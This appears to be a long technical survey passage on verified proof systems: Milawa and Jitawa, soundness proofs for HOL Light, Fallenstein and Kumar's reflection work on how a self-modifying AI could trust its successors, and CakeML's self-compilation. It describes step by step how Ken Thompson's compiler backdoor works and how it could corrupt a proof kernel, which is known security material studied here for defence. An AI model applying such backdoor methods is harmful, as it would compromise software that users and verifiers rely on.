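The source code of a Common Lisp system is typically 15 to 50 MB, far larger than Milawa's kernel. Magnus Myreen had already verified a small Lisp interpreter, but it was much too slow for Milawa and could not hold Milawa's large proofs in memory. He and Davis therefore designed a new Lisp runtime, Jitawa, and verified it in HOL4. Jitawa reads and prints expressions, reclaims unused memory and compiles each function to machine code when the user defines it. Milawa needs this compilation because each new checker is defined in the middle of a run and then has to process gigabytes of proofs.

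Myreen and Davis began with a specification of about 400 lines that describes what a Lisp program should compute and print, without mentioning memory layout or machine code. They then verified Jitawa against this specification in stages:

1. They proved that short pieces of x86 machine code correctly carry out basic Lisp operations, such as taking the first half of a pair.
2. A tool combined these pieces into machine code for Jitawa's compiler and produced a HOL4 theorem that the result was correct.
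3. They proved that the code this compiler generates does what the Lisp source requires.
4. They verified the code for reading and printing, and joined all the parts into a loop that reads an expression, compiles it, runs it and prints the result.

The resulting theorem applies when Jitawa starts with enough memory allocated and the Lisp program terminates on its input. Under these conditions, Jitawa either produces the output the specification requires or stops with an error message. If it runs out of space, for example, it must report this rather than continue with corrupted data.

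The verified code did not work the first time. Myreen and Davis explain that their model of the 64-bit x86 processor contained bugs. They had proved the code correct for a machine that differed from the real one, so the proof could not reveal this kind of error, and it was found only by running the program.

Jitawa, whose compiler performs almost no optimisations, completed Milawa's full sequence of proofs in 128 hours, eight times as long as Clozure. It read the 4 GB file faster, in 79 seconds compared with Clozure's 716. A small, unverified C program allocates the memory and starts Jitawa, which also calls standard C routines for input and output.

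The publications give different sizes for the same programs. Some put the kernel at 2,000 lines and others at 1,700. The difference matches the 300 extra lines that the kernel needs on Common Lisp but not on Jitawa. Myreen and Davis do not count those lines as part of the kernel. The figure of 800 lines covers only checker A. For Jitawa, the original figure of 7,500 lines is rounded from 7,423 machine instructions. The 2015 article on Milawa's soundness gives 8,200 without explaining the increase, and adds 200 lines of C and 200 of assembly for starting the program.

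### The soundness theorem

When Jitawa first ran Milawa, no formal proof connected the two, and confidence in the kernel still depended on people reading its code. Myreen and Davis then used HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that the kernel implements it correctly.

Myreen and Davis defined what it means for a Milawa formula to be true and proved that each of the logic's 13 inference rules preserves truth. Each new function definition also extends the logic, and is harmless only if some function satisfies it. Myreen and Davis proved that the termination proof Milawa requires from the user guarantees that such a function exists.

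For the kernel, a tool translated the Lisp source into HOL4 functions and proved that each translation gives the same results as the original. Myreen and Davis then proved that two facts remain true after every command:

- every recorded theorem follows from the inference rules;
- the current checker accepts only formulas that follow from the inference rules.

The switch command needs the most care because it lets users replace part of the kernel with their own code. If the current checker has accepted the fidelity claim for B, then the claim can be derived from the inference rules, and it is true because those rules are sound. So whenever B accepts φ, an A-proof of φ exists, even if nobody builds it. Myreen and Davis had separately proved that A follows the inference rules, so φ can be derived from them too. The same reasoning applies to every later switch, whatever checker the user installs.

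Combining these results with the theorem about Jitawa gives an end-to-end theorem, a single theorem that links the meaning of the logic to the machine code. In words:

If Jitawa starts with enough memory on a processor that behaves like the HOL4 model, and is given Milawa's kernel followed by any input, it will either stop with an error message or finish successfully. In a successful run, every formula it prints as a theorem is true.

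A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy this theorem, but the completed 128-hour run shows that Jitawa is not such a program. The run also extends the guarantee to the level 11 prover, because the theorem holds for any input, including the commands that install level 11. The ACL2 manual's *MILAWA* page accordingly describes the combined result as correctness of the full prover down to the x86 code.

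Milawa could not have proved its own logic sound, because soundness implies consistency, which Milawa's logic cannot prove about itself if it is consistent. The soundness proof was possible in HOL4 because higher-order logic is strong enough to define truth for Milawa's formulas without an extra axiom. Davis points out that provers of the same family as Milawa have verified processor models, machine-code programs and compilers, so Gödel's theorem does not rule out using Milawa for the proofs about its kernel's code and Jitawa. The advantage of doing those proofs in HOL4 is that a separate program checked them.

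The work also tested Davis's assumption that people could establish the kernel's correctness by reading it. The HOL4 proof uncovered two bugs: the kernel's initial function table had an omission, and the kernel accepted definitions with malformed parameter lists. Myreen and Davis saw no way to derive a false statement from either bug. Both appear in the printed text of Davis's thesis, and many careful readers of the text and the code had missed them.

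Developing and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years. Myreen and Davis credit part of their success to Milawa's simple logic, which is close to its programming language and weak enough to prove sound directly in HOL4. They expected HOL Light to be considerably harder to verify, because its logic is much more powerful and its kernel is written in a more elaborate language.

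## HOL Light: proving the logic sound from a stronger assumption

HOL4 could prove Milawa's logic sound because higher-order logic is much stronger than Milawa's. HOL Light implements higher-order logic itself, so a HOL prover's logic is no stronger than the one it would verify, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a plain proof of consistency. Harrison came close in 2006 with two proofs, one that removed an axiom from the logic being verified and another that added an axiom to the logic used for the proof.

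### Ten rules and three axioms

Every expression in higher-order logic is a term, and every term has a type. The basic types are bool, which contains the two truth values, and ind, a type of unspecified "individuals". If σ and τ are types, so is σ → τ, the type of functions from σ to τ. A type variable such as α can stand for any type, so one definition of list reversal works for lists of anything. This is called polymorphism.

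A term is a variable, a constant, an application f x, or an abstraction λx. t, which denotes the function that takes x to t. A formula is a term of type bool. The logic is "higher-order" because its quantifiers range over functions and properties as well as individuals.

The kernel builds theorems of the form Γ ⊢ p, meaning that p follows from the assumptions in Γ. It has ten rules:

| Rule | What it returns |
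|---|---|
| REFL | t = t |
| TRANS | s = u, from s = t and t = u |
| MK_COMB | s u = t v, from s = t and u = v |
| ABS | (λx. s) = (λx. t), from s = t, if x is not free in the assumptions |
| BETA | (λx. t) x = t |
| ASSUME | p, on the assumption p |
| EQ_MP | q, from p = q and p |
| DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE | p = q, from a proof of p that may assume q and a proof of q that may assume p |
| INST | a theorem with terms in place of some variables |
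| INST_TYPE | a theorem with types in place of some type variables |

Equality is the only constant in these rules, and HOL Light defines the other logical constants from it. True is the formula (λp. p) = (λp. p), which REFL proves in one step. "For all x, P x" becomes P = (λx. True), meaning that P returns true for every x. False is ∀p. p, the claim that every statement holds.

Three axioms then supply the mathematics:

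- **Extensionality:** (λx. t x) = t. With this axiom, two functions that always give the same values are equal.
- **Choice:** an operator ε picks an object with the property P whenever one exists. HOL Light also needs this axiom to prove that every formula is either true or false.
- **Infinity:** some function from ind to itself never gives two individuals the same value, yet misses at least one individual. Adding 1 does this on the natural numbers, where it misses 0. No function on a finite type can do it.

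### One proof, run twice

Harrison's two theorems, with ∞ for the axiom of infinity and I for his new axiom, are:

HOL ⊢ Con(HOL − ∞)

HOL + I ⊢ Con(HOL)

Both proofs build a model in which each type of the object logic becomes a set, so the host needs a universe large enough to hold all those sets. If ind is the set of natural numbers, then ind → bool is as large as the set of all sets of natural numbers, (ind → bool) → bool is larger still, and so on without end. HOL has a type of each of these sizes, but it cannot prove that any single type is larger than all of them.

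Axiom I is the assumption, described earlier, that some universe is larger than the set that models ind and larger than the power set of any set smaller than itself.

If the logic being modelled lacks the axiom of infinity, ordinary HOL can prove that such a universe exists. Every type built from ind and bool can then be finite. The natural numbers can serve as the universe because they outnumber any finite set, and a finite set has only finitely many subsets. Harrison could therefore use almost the same proof for both theorems. Kumar and colleagues describe how a user can switch between the versions by rearranging comments in his files. Only the full version needs an extra final step, which shows that the axiom of infinity is true in the model.

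Gödel's theorem forbids HOL ⊢ Con(HOL), so one of the two theorems proves the consistency of a weaker logic and the other assumes an extra axiom, I. If HOL is consistent, it cannot prove that a universe satisfying axiom I exists, because Harrison's argument would then give a proof of Con(HOL) in HOL. Ordinary set theory can prove that such a universe exists, and Harrison saw "nothing dubious or recherché" about the axiom.

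### Types as sets and terms as elements

Harrison gave HOL formulas a meaning by assigning a non-empty set to each type. The set for bool has two elements, true and false. The set for σ → τ contains every function from the set for σ to the set for τ. A type variable may stand for any non-empty set.

Each term then denotes an element of the set for its type. Write ⟦t⟧ for the element that t denotes. A valuation chooses a value for every variable, and the rest follows from the structure of the term:

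- ⟦x⟧ is the value that the valuation gives to x.
- ⟦s = t⟧ is true if ⟦s⟧ and ⟦t⟧ are the same element, and false otherwise.
- ⟦f x⟧ is the result of applying the function ⟦f⟧ to ⟦x⟧.
- ⟦λx. t⟧ is the function that sends each element a to the value of ⟦t⟧ when x has the value a.

For example, suppose x and y have type bool and y has the value true. Then λx. x = y denotes the function that sends true to true and false to false.

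Γ ⊨ p means that p is true under every valuation that makes all the assumptions in Γ true. Harrison's soundness theorem is that Γ ⊢ p implies Γ ⊨ p. He proves it by showing that each of the ten rules preserves truth.

Take EQ_MP. Given Γ ⊢ p = q and Δ ⊢ p′, it returns Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ q. Here p′ must be the same formula as p, except that the names of bound variables may differ, as in λx. x and λz. z. The argument runs:

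1. Choose any valuation that makes every assumption in Γ and Δ true.
2. Γ ⊨ p = q, so ⟦p = q⟧ is true under this valuation.
3. By the clause for equality, ⟦p⟧ and ⟦q⟧ are the same element.
4. Δ ⊨ p′, so ⟦p′⟧ is true.
5. Renaming bound variables does not change what a formula denotes, so ⟦p⟧ is true.
6. By steps 3 and 5, ⟦q⟧ is true.

Nothing in the argument depends on which valuation was chosen at step 1, so Γ ∪ Δ ⊨ q.

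The same method shows why ABS has its condition. ASSUME proves x = True on the assumption x = True. Without the condition, ABS would then return (λx. x) = (λx. True) on the same assumption. A valuation that makes x true satisfies the assumption, but the conclusion is false because the two functions differ when applied to False.

Consistency follows from soundness, as it did for Milawa. If x and y are variables of type bool, some valuation makes x true and y false, so HOL cannot prove x = y without assumptions.

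### The renaming code

INST_TYPE gave Harrison the most trouble. HOL Light treats two variables as different if they have the same name but different types. In λx. x, for example, the x after the λ might have type bool and the x in the body type α. This function ignores its argument and returns the value of the second x. If INST_TYPE simply replaced α with bool, the two variables would become the same, and the function would return its argument instead. To prevent this, the kernel has to detect the clash and rename the bound variable.

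The kernel's code walks through the term and raises an exception when it finds a clash. It then returns to the abstraction responsible, renames its variable and tries again. Harrison modelled this procedure inside HOL and proved that it has the right effect on meanings. Informally, evaluating a term after changing its types gives the same element as evaluating the original term with the type variables reinterpreted. He wrote that he was "genuinely pleased to have finally convinced" himself that the renaming methods were correct, because his practical worries were about them.

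The main lemma took Harrison 377 lines of proof. Kumar and colleagues later proved the corresponding lemma in 47 lines by translating terms into a notation that uses numbers instead of names to show which abstraction each variable belongs to. Two further lemmas about this translation took 166 lines.

Harrison's model follows the kernel's code closely but not exactly. He replaced exceptions with ordinary return values and left out an optimisation that avoids rebuilding unchanged terms. His proof also did not cover a weakness he knew of in OCaml, the language HOL Light is written in. At the time, a program could alter OCaml strings after creating them. HOL Light stores names as strings, so a user's program could change a name inside a finished theorem without going through the kernel.

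### Definitions

The largest omission was HOL Light's two principles of definition. Harrison's model has a fixed set of types and constants, and treats "and", "or" and the other connectives as abbreviations outside the logic. In the real system, users regularly add new constants and types, and each definition adds an axiom. The early HOL flaw described earlier, which led to true = false, came from a rule for definitions of the form c = t, which seem harmless because they only name something that already exists.

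A system that let users define the same constant twice would also be unsound. A user could define c as True, prove c = True, then redefine c as False and prove c = False. The old theorem would still be there, and the two together would give True = False.

A definition of a type can fail in another way. HOL Light lets a user define a new type from the members of an existing type that have some property P. For example, the user could define a type of even numbers from the type of numbers. The definition introduces two functions: rep takes an object of the new type to the old object that represents it, and abs goes back. It also adds two axioms:

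- abs (rep a) = a
- P r = (rep (abs r) = r)

Suppose nothing has property P. Substituting rep a for r in the second axiom gives P (rep a) = (rep (abs (rep a)) = rep a). The right-hand side is true by the first axiom, so rep a has property P. This contradicts the assumption, and False follows. The kernel prevents this by requiring a theorem that some object has property P before it accepts the definition.

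Kumar and colleagues proved the rules of definition sound. In their version, each theorem belongs to a theory, which records the current types, constants and axioms. They call a change to the theory sound if every model of the old theory can be extended to a model of the new one without altering what the existing types and constants mean.

The extended model interprets a new type as the subset of the old type's set that P picks out. The kernel requires a theorem that ensures this subset is not empty. The model gives a new constant defined as t the same value as t. This works only if t has one value for each choice of types in the constant's own type. HOL Light therefore requires every type variable in t to appear in the type of t, which blocks the early HOL flaw. The proof for type definitions took around 400 lines, and the one for constants around 200.

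Their rule for constants is more general than c = t. A user can introduce several constants at once and reveal only a property they share, after showing that some values have that property. For example, a user could introduce a number n with the property n > 5 by showing that 6 has it. Nobody could later prove n = 6, because 7 also has the property. According to Kumar and colleagues, their soundness proof cleared the way for HOL systems to adopt this rule.

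Users can also add arbitrary axioms, and no general theorem could show that this is safe. Kumar and colleagues instead checked HOL Light's three axioms one by one. They then proved that any theory built from these axioms by definitions alone has a model, subject to an assumption about sets.

### Set theory as a hypothesis

Harrison added axiom I to HOL Light itself for his proof about the full logic. Kumar and colleagues left HOL4's axioms alone and put the assumption in the statement of each theorem. They took an unspecified type U, whose members play the part of sets, and an unspecified relation mem, to be read as "is a member of". Their theorems have the form:

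If mem satisfies the axioms of set theory, then …

The axioms are those of Ernst Zermelo's original set theory, which is weaker than ZFC. They allow one to form pairs, unions, sets of all subsets, and the subset of a given set that has some property. They also make two sets equal if they have the same members. Kumar and colleagues kept the existence of an infinite set as a separate assumption, so that a reader can see which results need it:

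| Result | Assumptions about mem |
|---|---|
| Every theorem derivable by HOL's rules is true in all models of its theory | Zermelo's axioms without infinity |
| HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent | Zermelo's axioms without infinity |
| Full HOL is consistent | Zermelo's axioms and an infinite set |

HOL4 can remove the assumption from the first two rows, because such a relation exists on the natural numbers. In this relation, n is a member of m if the digit for 2ⁿ in the binary form of m is 1. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so its members are 0 and 2. The number 0 has no members, so it codes the empty set. Every number codes a finite set, and every set built up from the empty set in finitely many steps has a number.

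The last row has no such example, because one would yield a proof of Con(HOL) in HOL4. Kumar and colleagues therefore left U unspecified. If they had fixed it as the natural numbers, the assumption of an infinite set would have been false, and the theorem about full HOL would have been vacuously true and so worthless. Any theorem with a hypothesis carries this risk, so readers have to check that the hypothesis could hold.

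HOL4 can prove the rules of its own logic sound without contradicting Gödel's theorem, because the proof leaves open whether the axioms have a model. Kumar and colleagues compare the result to a standard textbook exercise of proving first-order logic sound in a set theory itself formulated in first-order logic.

Kumar and colleagues also found several mistakes, since corrected by Rob Arthan, in the formal description of the logic's semantics for ProofPower, another HOL system. The description dated from the early 1990s, but nobody had carried out proofs about it. Kumar and colleagues also implemented the kernel in the language CakeML, and this implementation became the starting point for Candle.

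### The problem of trusting a successor

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) applied this semantics to a problem about artificial intelligence. Benja Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces the underlying theory, by Fallenstein and Nate Soares, as a study of how an AI system can reason reliably about its own future versions. A self-improving system must decide whether to hand over to a successor that may be more capable. It cannot work out each of the successor's actions beforehand, because one "can reason only abstractly about a more powerful reasoner" (Kumar, 2017, slides). It therefore needs general grounds for trusting those actions.

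Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. If the part that handles replacement never changes, the system can require a proof that the new version won't overwrite the file before the next replacement, and check that the replacement code is unchanged. The designers need to establish only once that the proof checker is correct and that the statements it accepts as proved are true.

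Now suppose an update may also change the replacement code. The system works in a theory T and installs version v only if T proves that v is safe. Version v will in turn install version w if T proves that w is safe. To prove v safe, the system must show that any w installed by v will be safe. It hasn't seen w yet, and knows only that T will have proved w safe. It therefore needs this implication for every possible w:

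If T proves that w is safe, then w is safe.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove the implication only for each w that it can already prove safe. The system therefore cannot proceed, even though v would follow the same standard of proof as the system does.

One workaround is for each version to use a weaker theory than the version before, so that the earlier theory can prove the later one sound. But each update then reduces the system's reasoning power, and after enough updates the theory is too weak to prove another version sound.

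### From provable to true

Fallenstein and Kumar began with a single step of trust. They call the object logic inner HOL and the host logic outer HOL. Let φ be a formula of outer HOL, and ⌜φ⌝ its counterpart in inner HOL, which is a piece of data that outer HOL can reason about. They wanted theorems of this form:

If inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then φ.

The soundness theorem shows that if inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then ⌜φ⌝ is true in every model. This doesn't by itself establish φ, because ⌜φ⌝ is about whatever sets the model contains, while φ is about the numbers, lists and other objects of outer HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore had to build a model in which the two formulas mean the same thing.

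Their model contains a copy of each outer type that φ uses. A function called to_inner takes each object to its copy. For the term Suc x, the number after x, their program produces a theorem that amounts to:

⟦⌜Suc x⌝⟧ = to_inner (Suc x)

The program works upwards from the smallest parts of a term. If it has such theorems for a function and its argument, it combines them into one for the application. When a term uses user-defined constants or types, the program replays their definitions in inner HOL and gives them matching meanings in the model. For a whole formula, the resulting theorem shows that ⌜φ⌝ is true in the model exactly when φ is true. Together with soundness, this theorem gives φ.

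MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes polymorphism as the most important difficulty that the earlier theory had not made obvious. A polymorphic constant has infinitely many versions, one for each type. The program fixes the meaning of only the finitely many versions that φ uses. It also labels the copies of different types to tell these versions apart.

This requires a universe of sets, called µ. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that µ has the size of an inaccessible cardinal and is larger than ind. This assumption is stronger than a model of HOL needs, but set theorists have studied it closely. Fallenstein and Kumar also proved in HOL4 that it implies the set-theoretic axioms. The formula φ may not mention µ, because the universe cannot contain a copy of itself.

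The method works for any φ that meets this condition, even if φ is false. In that case, the implication means that inner HOL cannot prove ⌜φ⌝. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because outer HOL assumes an inaccessible cardinal and the inner proof cannot use that assumption.

### A chain of stronger assumptions

The restriction on the inner proof is a problem for self-replacement. The first version of the operating system relies on an inaccessible cardinal to trust the second, but the second cannot use the same assumption to trust a third. If the second version assumes one inaccessible, the first must assume two. In general, trusting proofs that assume n inaccessibles requires assuming n + 1.

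Fallenstein and Soares had proposed a technique called model polymorphism to deal with this, and Fallenstein and Kumar implemented it. Let LCA(n) be the assumption that µ tops a chain of n inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the next. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. A version must come with a proof of this formula before the system will install it:

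For every t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v).

The designers want to prove the same formula for the initial version, v₀. For t = 0, they verify v₀ apart from its replacement mechanism. For t + 1, the argument is:

1. Assume LCA(t + 1), and suppose v₀ installs v.
2. Inner HOL has then proved that LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v), for every t.
3. By the reflection principle, LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v). The extra inaccessible pays for the step from "provable" to "true".
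4. So v and its successors are safe for t updates.
5. Since this holds for every v that v₀ could install, v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates.

Each update uses up one inaccessible cardinal but leaves one fewer update to justify. The formula therefore keeps the same form from version to version, and v can use the same argument to justify its own successors. Every version works in ordinary HOL and proves the same kind of conditional statement, so the theory does not become weaker.

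To conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates, the designers still have to assume LCA(t) for every t, an assumption that no version proves. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that it would follow from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger kind of infinity, but their definition needs only one inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many other inaccessible cardinals below it. Both assumptions are far stronger than the axiom Harrison used.

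### What Fallenstein and Kumar built and what remains

The implementation is about 1,800 lines of ML, supported by about 1,000 lines of proofs. Given a definition of Safe without type variables, it produces the reflection theorem used in step 3. Fallenstein and Kumar did not build the operating system or any other self-replacing program. They leave Safe as a placeholder, and their concrete example of a definition is just that one number is not the successor of another.

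They left an actual self-modifying system to future work. MIRI announced that toy agents inside a HOL prover would come next, and the Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* lists a grant of $36,750 to Kumar for the project. Kumar's slides describe the aim as implementing a model of such a reflection principle and seeing whether the details work out and how hard it is.

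The construction removes only one obstacle to trusting a successor. Somebody must still define "safe" as a formula and prove that the first version satisfies it. The proof checker must also run correctly as a program. Most importantly, the method applies to systems that accept a successor because of a formal proof. Kumar defends formal logic as a concrete setting for studying abstract reasoning and says it "seems to generalise". The HOL4 work does not test that claim, which would matter a great deal for AI systems whose decisions don't rest on proofs.

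There may be less demanding ways around Löb's theorem. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) suggests that a system could prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety itself. "Tiling" refers to agents that approve successors built like themselves. Milawa's fidelity claims similarly conclude that something is provable rather than true, so they need no large cardinals.

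Milawa accepts a new proof checker only if it proves nothing that the old one couldn't. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest a version of HOL that would accept any new checker proved sound, even if it could prove more than the old one. They leave open how the two approaches would compare in practice.

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes a working system closer to Milawa's. It is a stack of interpreters, programs that run other programs, each of which can be modified from the level below. Every modification needs a proof, checked by Lean's kernel, that existing programs will still give the same results. For example, the system accepted a change that lets a number act as a function, so that (2 3 4), which previously had no meaning, evaluates to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result.

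In Amin's design, a language model may propose both a change and its proof, since only the kernel has to be trusted. The rules for accepting changes can also change, with approval from the level above. Amin lists the proof theory of this repeated reflection among the open questions.

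## CakeML: a verified compiler that compiles itself inside the logic

The proofs about HOL Light cover its logic and its kernel's source code, but users also have to trust the compiler that translates that source into machine code. In 1984 Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can put a backdoor into a program even if the source code of both is clean. CakeML, a compiler verified in HOL4, addresses this attack with a theorem about its own machine code.

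### Thompson's backdoor

Thompson (1984) points out in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that the C compiler is itself written in C, so an older copy of the compiler has to compile each new version. The compiler's binary, the machine code that runs, can therefore contain information that its source lacks. For example, C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab character, which has the code 11. Somebody first had to write the number 11 in the compiler's source. After compiling that version, they could replace the number with `'\v'`, because the new binary already contained the rule that `\v` means 11. Each binary would then copy the rule into the next.

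Thompson hid a backdoor in the same way:

1. He changed the compiler's source so that the compiler would recognise Unix's login program and add code to it. The altered login program accepted a secret password for any user.
2. He added a second change that made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this source, installed the binary as the official compiler, and removed both changes from the source.

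Anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler doesn't help, because the old binary puts both changes back. Criminals have used related methods. *Ken Thompson* (2016), a programmer's blog post, mentions malware that attacked the Delphi compiler in 2009 and Apple's Xcode in 2015.

An attacker could use the same trick against a proof assistant. A corrupt compiler could recognise the source of a kernel and add code that accepts any statement about lift doors as a theorem. A proof that the kernel's source is correct would still be valid, because the compiler adds the fault. Verifying the compiler's source wouldn't help either if the corrupt binary then compiled it. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects a user from untrusted code, but a proof about the binary could.

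### A compiler in two lines

A toy compiler shows how to get such a proof. Its source language contains only numbers and addition:

```
compile (Num n)   = [mov rax n]
compile (Add a b) = compile a ++ [push rax] ++ compile b
                    ++ [pop rdi; add rax rdi]
```

Here `rax` and `rdi` are registers, small storage slots inside the processor, and `++` joins two lists. `push` saves a value on a stack, and `pop` retrieves the value saved last. In *We bootstrapped a verified compiler for an imperative language in Rocq*, Korban uses the final two instructions for addition.

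To compile 2 + 3, apply the second equation once and the first equation twice:

compile (Add (Num 2) (Num 3))
= compile (Num 2) ++ [push rax] ++ compile (Num 3) ++ [pop rdi; add rax rdi]
= [mov rax 2; push rax; mov rax 3; pop rdi; add rax rdi]

The resulting code puts 2 in `rax`, saves it, puts 3 in `rax`, retrieves the 2 into `rdi` and adds the two, which leaves 5 in `rax`.

The correctness theorem for this compiler is that, for every expression e, running compile e leaves the value of e in `rax` and leaves the stack as it was. The proof is by induction on e. A number needs only one instruction. For Add a b, assume that the theorem holds for a and b. The code for a then leaves a's value in `rax`, and `push` saves it. The code for b leaves b's value in `rax`, with a's value still on top of the stack, and the last two instructions add them. (The theorem also needs the assumptions that the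 numbers fit in a register and that the stack has room.)

Inside a prover, the two equations are a definition, and each line of the calculation above is a proof step. The calculation therefore ends in a theorem:

⊢ compile (Add (Num 2) (Num 3)) = [mov rax 2; push rax; mov rax 3; pop rdi; add rax rdi]

This is in-logic compilation. Together with the correctness theorem, it proves that these five instructions leave 5 in `rax`. The final theorem doesn't mention the compiler, so a reader doesn't have to understand or trust the compiler.

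The toy can't compile itself, because its language lacks the lists and functions that the definition of compile uses. Myreen (2021), in *A minimalistic verified bootstrapped compiler (proof pearl)*, shows how to develop a small verified compiler that can. Compiling a compiler with itself is called bootstrapping. If the toy's language had the missing features, the steps would be:

1. Define compile as a function in the prover's logic and prove it correct.
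2. Write the same compiler as a program, compile_prog, in the toy's source language, and prove that it computes the same function.
3. Evaluate compile on compile_prog by proof steps, which gives ⊢ compile compile_prog = code.
4. Apply the correctness theorem to compile_prog. It follows that code behaves like compile_prog, and therefore implements compile.

No earlier binary of the compiler takes part in these steps, so there is none from which the new binary could inherit a backdoor.

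The evidence that the compiler is correct is the theorem from step 1, which holds for every source program, including compile_prog. The procedure may look like a kernel checking a proof of its own soundness, but it isn't circular, because it doesn't rely on the compiler's success on its own source as evidence of correctness. A faulty compiler might also compile itself without any error message. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem isn't an obstacle, because a theorem about what a compiler does doesn't imply that the prover's logic is consistent.

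### How CakeML compiles itself

CakeML is a programming language based on Standard ML, a member of the ML family that LCF-style provers use. It followed from the work on Jitawa, a verified Lisp system. In the slides for *CakeML*, their talk on the first version, Kumar, Myreen and colleagues (2014) ask, "Can we do the same for ML?" They also wanted to verify a HOL prover, as Myreen and Davis had verified Milawa. That prover, Candle, now runs on CakeML.

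The first version bootstrapped most of the compiler but not its last stage, which produced the x86 code, so its developers had to verify the machine code for that stage separately. *The verified CakeML compiler backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) describes a redesigned compiler that compiles all of itself. Like the toy, it begins as a set of HOL4 functions, which its developers proved correct.

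A tool called the translator then turns the functions into a CakeML program. Each time it runs, it also constructs a HOL4 proof that the generated program computes the same results as the original functions. Nobody has proved that the translator always works, but a bug in it would normally make this proof fail.

HOL4 functions are mathematical functions, so they cannot read files or print. Tan and colleagues wrote a few lines of CakeML by hand that read the user's options and source code, call the translated compiler and print what it returns. They proved that the whole program always finishes and prints exactly what the HOL4 functions specify.

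HOL4 next evaluates the compiler on this program. The result is a theorem of the form

⊢ compile config compiler_program = Some (code, data, config′)

where code is a specific list of bytes. This evaluation skips parsing and type checking. The translator has already produced the program as a syntax tree, the form that parsing would give, and an earlier theorem guarantees that it has no runtime errors.

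One part of the evaluation, assigning variables to registers, was too slow to do by proof. A processor has only a few registers, so the compiler must work out which variables can share one. Tan and colleagues ran an ordinary program outside the logic to find an assignment, and HOL4 then checked that no two variables in the same register would interfere. A wrong assignment would have failed the check, so the final theorem doesn't depend on that program being correct.

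Applying the correctness theorem to this result proves that the compiler's binary, when run on a source file, either prints exactly what the compiler function in HOL4 would return for that file or stops because it has run out of memory.

### What the correctness theorem guarantees

The compiler's correctness theorem compares the behaviour of a source program with that of its machine code. A behaviour is the list of the program's inputs and outputs, in order, together with how the program ends. If it never ends, the list may be infinite. Slightly simplified, the theorem is:

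Suppose that compile config prog = Some (code, data, config′), that prog has no runtime type errors, and that machine m is correctly set up to run code. Then

behaviours(m) ⊆ extend(behaviours(prog)).

The function extend adds to the source program's behaviours every version that stops early with an out-of-memory error. The machine code must therefore do exactly what the source specifies, except that it may run out of memory partway. The complete compiler includes type checking, so it does not need the condition about type errors, because Tan and colleagues proved that a well-typed program never has such an error.

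Suppose the lift manufacturer writes a program that closes the doors, starts the motor, stops the motor and opens the doors. The compiled program may run out of memory and stop after starting the motor. It can never open the doors before stopping the motor, because the source program never does so, even if it is cut short. The theorem therefore shows that compilation preserves guarantees that something bad never happens, but not guarantees that something good eventually does. If the motor keeps running until the program stops it, the manufacturer also needs a guarantee that the program will eventually stop it.

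As with Jitawa, a compiler whose output always stopped immediately would satisfy the theorem, but Tan and colleagues say users can easily confirm by experiment that CakeML doesn't do this. They kept the exception for running out of memory because CakeML doesn't limit the size of numbers and lists, whereas any real machine has finite memory. Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, calls this exception an "irritating get-out clause" and describes a later remedy. A method for calculating memory use, itself proved correct for the compiler, lets a user prove that a particular program stays within a fixed amount of memory. Such a program cannot run out of memory, so the guarantee that it eventually does something also holds for the machine code.

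The compiler may also return an error instead of code. If it reports a syntax or type error, the theorem guarantees that the source has one. It guarantees nothing about other errors, such as a jump in the machine code that is too long for the processor's instruction format. Tan and colleagues call these errors rare, and none occurred in their benchmarks.

The theorem also makes several assumptions about what happens outside the compiled program:

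- **The processor** follows HOL4's model of its instructions.
- **The starting state** is correct. For example, one register must hold the address where the program's memory begins. A short piece of assembly code arranges this, and nobody has verified it.
- **The operating system** leaves the program's memory alone. The model lets it interrupt after any instruction and change memory elsewhere, as long as it restores the program's registers before continuing.
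- **Calls to outside code**, such as those that read a file, behave as the model describes.

These assumptions explain why compiling inside HOL4 gives a stronger guarantee than running the finished compiler. Compiling inside HOL4 produces a theorem about the bytes of the user's program. The finished compiler prints those bytes inside a file of assembly code, which other tools must turn into a running program. Tan and colleagues had not modelled those tools, so they did not prove one theorem that covers both running the compiler and then running its output.

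### Passes, targets and cost

The project's website, CakeML, lists eight intermediate languages, down from 12 in 2019. Each is a little closer to machine code than the one before, and the compiler passes through them in stages:

1. It parses the source and infers the types.
2. It removes features that the processor has no equivalent for, such as modules and pattern matching.
3. It turns functions that a program passes around as values into ordinary data.
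4. It decides how to store numbers and lists as machine words, and adds a garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory.
5. It assigns variables to registers and lays out the stack.
6. It encodes each instruction as bytes and calculates the distances for jumps.

Most passes have a theorem that the program behaves identically before and after. The passes that fit data and the stack into finite memory introduce the out-of-memory exception. Each language also needs a definition of what its programs do, which is difficult because HOL4 functions must return a result and some programs run forever. The developers write this definition as an interpreter that runs for a limited number of steps. A program runs forever if the interpreter times out at every limit.

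The compiler produces code for six architectures: x86-64, ARMv7, ARMv8, MIPS, RISC-V and Silver, the instruction set of a small processor that members of the project verified. According to Myreen, the compiled programs are comparable in speed to those from established ML compilers. In 2019 the development contained about 100,000 lines of HOL4 proof scripts.

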